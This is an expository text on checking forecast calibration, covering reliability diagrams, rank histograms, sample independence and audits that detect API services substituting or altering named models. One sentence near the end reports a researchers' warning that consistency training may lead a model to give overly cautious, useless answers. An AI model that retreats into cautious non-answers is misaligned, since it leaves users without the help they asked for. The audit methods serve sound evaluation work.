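A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast ruled it out. One repair outside a 90% interval is weak evidence against a forecaster, since even a perfect forecaster's 90% intervals miss one time in ten. An outcome outside the range of ten samples is also weak evidence. If the samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the outcome, the outcome is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the order, so it falls outside their range 18% of the time. An evaluator can calculate a score from one outcome, but that score will usually depend mostly on luck.

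### Reliability diagrams and coverage counts

The standard test of stated probabilities over many outcomes is a reliability diagram. The evaluator groups forecasts with similar probabilities and plots how often the events in each group happened against the stated probability. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration. If 140 of 200 events with a stated probability of 80% happen, the point lies at 70%, which is 3.5 standard errors below the diagonal. If 14 of 20 happen, the point is in the same place, but the gap is only about one standard error.

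Evaluators often summarize the diagram by its average gap. With small groups, this makes good forecasters look worse than they are. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who states 80% shows an average gap of 7 percentage points in groups of 20 forecasts.

To check quantiles, the evaluator counts the outcomes below each one. About 10 of 100 repairs should take less time than the 10% quantile, and about 90 should take less than the 90% quantile, give or take three each. Checking the two quantiles separately is better than only counting the outcomes between them, because an 80% interval that is always a little too low can still contain 80% of the outcomes, with nearly all the misses above it.

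### An audit of models that return probabilities

Typed decision models, sold for use inside other software, take a text, a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) audited two whose developers give calibration as a training goal. Laya has public weights, while Jev 1.13 is available only through an API. In the main test, the models read 2,000 short requests in Portuguese and in English and chose which of five options described what the user wanted. The audit used half of the requests to adjust probabilities and thresholds and the other half to measure the results.

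Jev was right on 94.7% of the Portuguese requests, and the average gap in its reliability diagram was only 0.020. The vendor also writes that outcomes with a probability of 1.0 should occur 100% of the time. Among Jev's Portuguese answers with a probability of 1.00, 724 of 728 were right. Jev rounds to two decimals, so 1.00 can mean anything from 0.995 upwards, and the result is consistent with that, though it contradicts the vendor's statement read literally. The rounding also leaves the other options at zero, which gives the four errors an infinite logarithmic penalty. An outsider can't correct this with the usual method of recalibration, because it rescales the logarithms and can't change a zero.

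The average gap can be small overall but large for some kinds of request. After recalibration, one version of Laya had an average gap of 0.045 in Portuguese, but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. Some of that difference arises because the date-and-time group is smaller.

Brom also tested a common use of such probabilities, in which software acts alone when the probability is above a threshold and sends the other cases to a person. Suppose the owner wants 99% of the automatic decisions to be right. The obvious method chooses the lowest threshold that achieved 99% accuracy on a test sample. With samples of 1,000 cases, this let Jev decide 848 of every 1,000 Portuguese requests, but 39% of the samples led to a threshold with true accuracy below 99%. A stricter method, Learn then Test, starts from the highest threshold and lowers it only while there is strong evidence that accuracy is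 above the target. With this method, only 1.4% of the samples led to a threshold that missed the target, but Jev decided only 338 of every 1,000 requests.

Strong evidence requires many test cases. Under a similar rule that Brom examined, even a model that makes no errors needs 298 accepted test cases to qualify for 99%, or 58 for 95%. The guarantee holds only for data similar to that used to set the threshold. With a threshold set in English for 95% accuracy, Jev reliably met the target in only 8 of 51 other language settings. An outsider can run the whole audit through the API, but needs correct answers for cases like those the software will handle.

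### Rank histograms

For samples, the evaluator counts how many of them lie below each outcome. If the samples are 3, 4 and 8 days and the repair takes 5, the count is two. Three samples allow four possible counts, and all four are equally likely if the samples and the outcome are independent draws from the same distribution. A rank histogram shows how often each count occurred. These are the expected results for 100 repairs when the outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the samples have the right mean:

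| Standard deviation of the samples | None below | One below | Two below | Three below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 |
| 1 (correct) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 17 | 33 | 33 | 17 |

The histogram is U-shaped if the samples have too little spread and humped if they have too much. If the forecasts are consistently too short, the right-hand column is the tallest. With 100 repairs, the height of each column varies by about four repairs by chance.

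A histogram can be flat even when the forecasts are bad. Suppose the forecaster uses half the correct spread for four machines in every nine and double the correct spread for the other five. The U shape from the first group and the hump from the second cancel, so all four columns come out at 25 although every forecast has the wrong spread. The spread–error ratio has a similar weakness. Separate histograms for each kind of machine would reveal the problem, if the evaluator knows how to group the machines.

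The histogram also can't show whether someone drew the samples or chose them. A forecaster who always submits her 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles gets a flat histogram. If she submits the three values that are best under the unadjusted CRPS, at levels 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, the columns are 17%, 33%, 33% and 17%. Random draws with twice the correct spread would give the same columns to the nearest whole percent, so an evaluator could easily misdiagnose the forecast.

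### Where did the samples come from?

An evaluator can apply a proper score to a stated probability or quantile without knowing how the forecaster produced it. A fair score for samples is valid only if the samples are independent draws from one distribution. The evaluator therefore needs to know whether the forecaster drew them independently, which model and temperature produced them, and whether anyone discarded some.

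To test whether samples are independent, an outsider needs several sets of them for the same question. The average of m independent samples has 1/m the variance of a single sample. If a repair is equally likely to take 3, 4 or 8 days, single samples have a variance of 4.67, so the averages of independent sets of three should have a variance of 1.56. If a forecaster submits 3, 4 and 8 every time, the averages have zero variance. If a shared seed makes all three samples in each set identical, the averages have a variance of 4.67.

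An evaluator can detect some kinds of discarding by drawing new samples from the same model. Suppose a developer submits 30 repair times, none above ten days, but 10% of the evaluator's samples exceed ten days. A set of 30 unfiltered draws would have only about a 4% chance of containing no such value. But a developer who keeps the most evenly spaced sets may leave the overall proportions almost unchanged. The evaluator can avoid this problem by drawing the samples to be scored directly from the model.

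Even then, the service may not use the temperature the evaluator requested, and temperature directly changes how far samples spread. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *API-TAIL* for companies that host open-weight models. They sent 20 prompts at temperatures of 0 and 1 and compared the beginnings of the answers. They classified six of the 36 services with a complete check as ignoring the setting. Anyone with access to the API can run this check.

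### Is the service running the model it names?

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this question as a comparison of two sets of samples. The auditor sends the same prompts repeatedly to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and then calculates

(mean similarity within the trusted set) + (mean similarity within the API set) − 2 × (mean similarity between the sets).

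An auditor can check whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution by comparing how similar the answers are within and between the sets. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same character or token. The auditor adds the average similarity within the first set to the average within the second, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. This is the energy distance with similarities in place of distances and the signs reversed. The result is close to zero if both sets come from the same distribution. To find out whether luck could explain the result, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates it each time.

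In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median probability of 77.4% of detecting changes such as compressing the model's weights or watermarking its text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11. No audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every test, and examples of their answers suggest less variety than the original model's. Someone who measured uncertainty from those samples would have concluded that the model was overconfident.

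One company disclosed that it uses semantic caching, which reuses stored answers for similar requests. Repeated calls to such a service may return copies instead of new samples, so the number of independent samples could be much smaller than the number of calls.

An outsider's main obstacle is getting a trusted copy of the model. Anyone with enough computing power can run Llama, but if a developer keeps a model's weights private and is the only one selling access to it, the best available reference is a set of earlier answers from the same API.

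Later methods need fewer calls or detect smaller changes. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based uniformity test that takes one API answer per prompt and ranks it against about 100 answers from a local copy of the model, whose token probabilities it also needs. If the API serves the same model, the ranks should be uniform, as in a rank histogram. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but only if the provider returns token probabilities. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller with the developer's official API, using questions at the edge of the model's knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions in its main test and rejected none of 16 genuine services. Because it selects questions with stable answers, it identifies the model but reveals little about the spread of the model's samples.

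A dishonest service may use a substitute model for only some of its answers. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, detect this by asking for random numbers and strings, because language models' biases in producing them help identify the model. The auditor first collects answers from the genuine model and likely substitutes, and measures how often each gives an answer that is unusual for the genuine model. If those rates are 2% and 42%, and 14% of the service's answers are unusual, the substitute is probably handling (14 − 2)/(42 − 2), or 30%, of the requests. For pairs of models different enough to test, the method detected a 30% substitution 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases.

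Substitution is a concern. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of unofficial resellers in which about 46% of services failed an identity test. But a difference doesn't prove fraud. Their method also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of companies that offered the same model, because the companies compressed or ran it differently.

Mei and colleagues designed API-TAIL to tolerate such differences. The auditor runs the named model locally and measures how unlikely each returned answer is under that model, compared with a typical sample. The software then finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch and counts the answers that are still too unlikely by more than three standard deviations. Fitting the temperature accounts for an honest change of settings, because that affects the whole batch, but a substituted model still leaves individual answers that don't fit.

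With 200 requests, API-TAIL kept false alarms below 7% on all 26 ordinary services. It detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test detected no 10% substitutions once they allowed for the same legitimate variation, although Mei and colleagues made those adaptations themselves. On long answers, API-TAIL detected the substitution at most 7% of the time when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform.

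### Comparing one format with another

If a model can produce more than one kind of report, an evaluator can compare them. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* compares the confidence a model reports before answering with the share of 100 sampled answers that are right. Repeated answers reduce the noise that would otherwise hide accurate confidence. For example, if a model reports 60% confidence on a question it gets right 60% of the time, its average Brier score against single answers is 0.24, but its squared error against its true success rate is zero.

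The results varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-20B's stated confidence had a squared error of 0.019 on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 0.306 for confidences picked at random. Qwen3-8B did worse than random on a set of difficult factual questions, with a squared error of 0.467 compared with 0.311.

Correcting for the number of sampled answers lowers the squared error by at most 0.0025 with 100 answers, but by up to 0.028 with ten. The larger figure is more than GPT-OSS-20B's error on the mathematics problems. Without the correction, ten answers could make an accurate model look clearly miscalibrated. An outsider can run this test through an API, but has to know the right answers and pay for the repeated calls.

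An evaluator who doesn't have the right answers can still check whether a model's stated distribution matches its samples. If they differ, at least one is wrong, but both can be wrong even when they match.

Developers could also train models to make the two agree. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) taught a model to imitate 100 named coins with different biases. The training data included example flips for every coin but stated the bias for only half of them. The model learned to imitate the other half too, but could not state their biases accurately. The researchers then used 40 coins from that second half for consistency training, which rewarded the model for stating a bias that made its own flips likely. The reward was the logarithmic score with its sign reversed.

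On the ten coins left out of this step, the R² between stated biases and the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64 (1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than stating the average for every coin). Training on the true biases of the 40 coins gave a similar R² of 0.62. Ten coins are a small test. The model also produced the flips as a sequence within one answer, so the result doesn't show whether the stated biases would match flips from separate calls.

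Consistency training could also make two reports agree on a wrong value. Pres, Li and colleagues warn that a model may learn to give overly cautious answers that avoid contradiction but are of little use, and they recommend combining consistency with ordinary training objectives. Agreement between two formats is also weaker evidence of quality once a developer has trained for it.

### Reading the distribution inside the model

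A model's internal activity may reveal its distribution over answers before it writes one. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) asked Llama 2 7B to continue series of numbers. They used a probe, a small separate network, to predict seven quantiles of the model's next number from its internal activity. They trained the probe to minimize the pinball loss on up to 100 sampled continuations of each series.

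On new artificial series, the probe's 90% intervals contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the model's samples. With real data from 31 collections, they contained 88.5% when the probe had trained on other series from the same collections and 82.1% when the collections were new to it. The intervals of a probe trained only on artificial series contained 67.7%. These figures measure how well the probe predicts the model's samples and don't show whether the model predicts real outcomes well.

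A similar probe can estimate whether the model will answer a question correctly. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, a probe's squared error for Olmo 3 7B on general-knowledge questions was 0.110, compared with 0.272 for the model's stated confidence. Running the probe takes less compute than generating a single token.

Probes could let an auditor check samples against the distribution inside the model without drawing a new set each time. But each model needs its own probe, and the auditor needs access to the model's internal activity, which an ordinary API doesn't provide. For a closed model, only the developer, or an auditor given access by the developer, can make this check.
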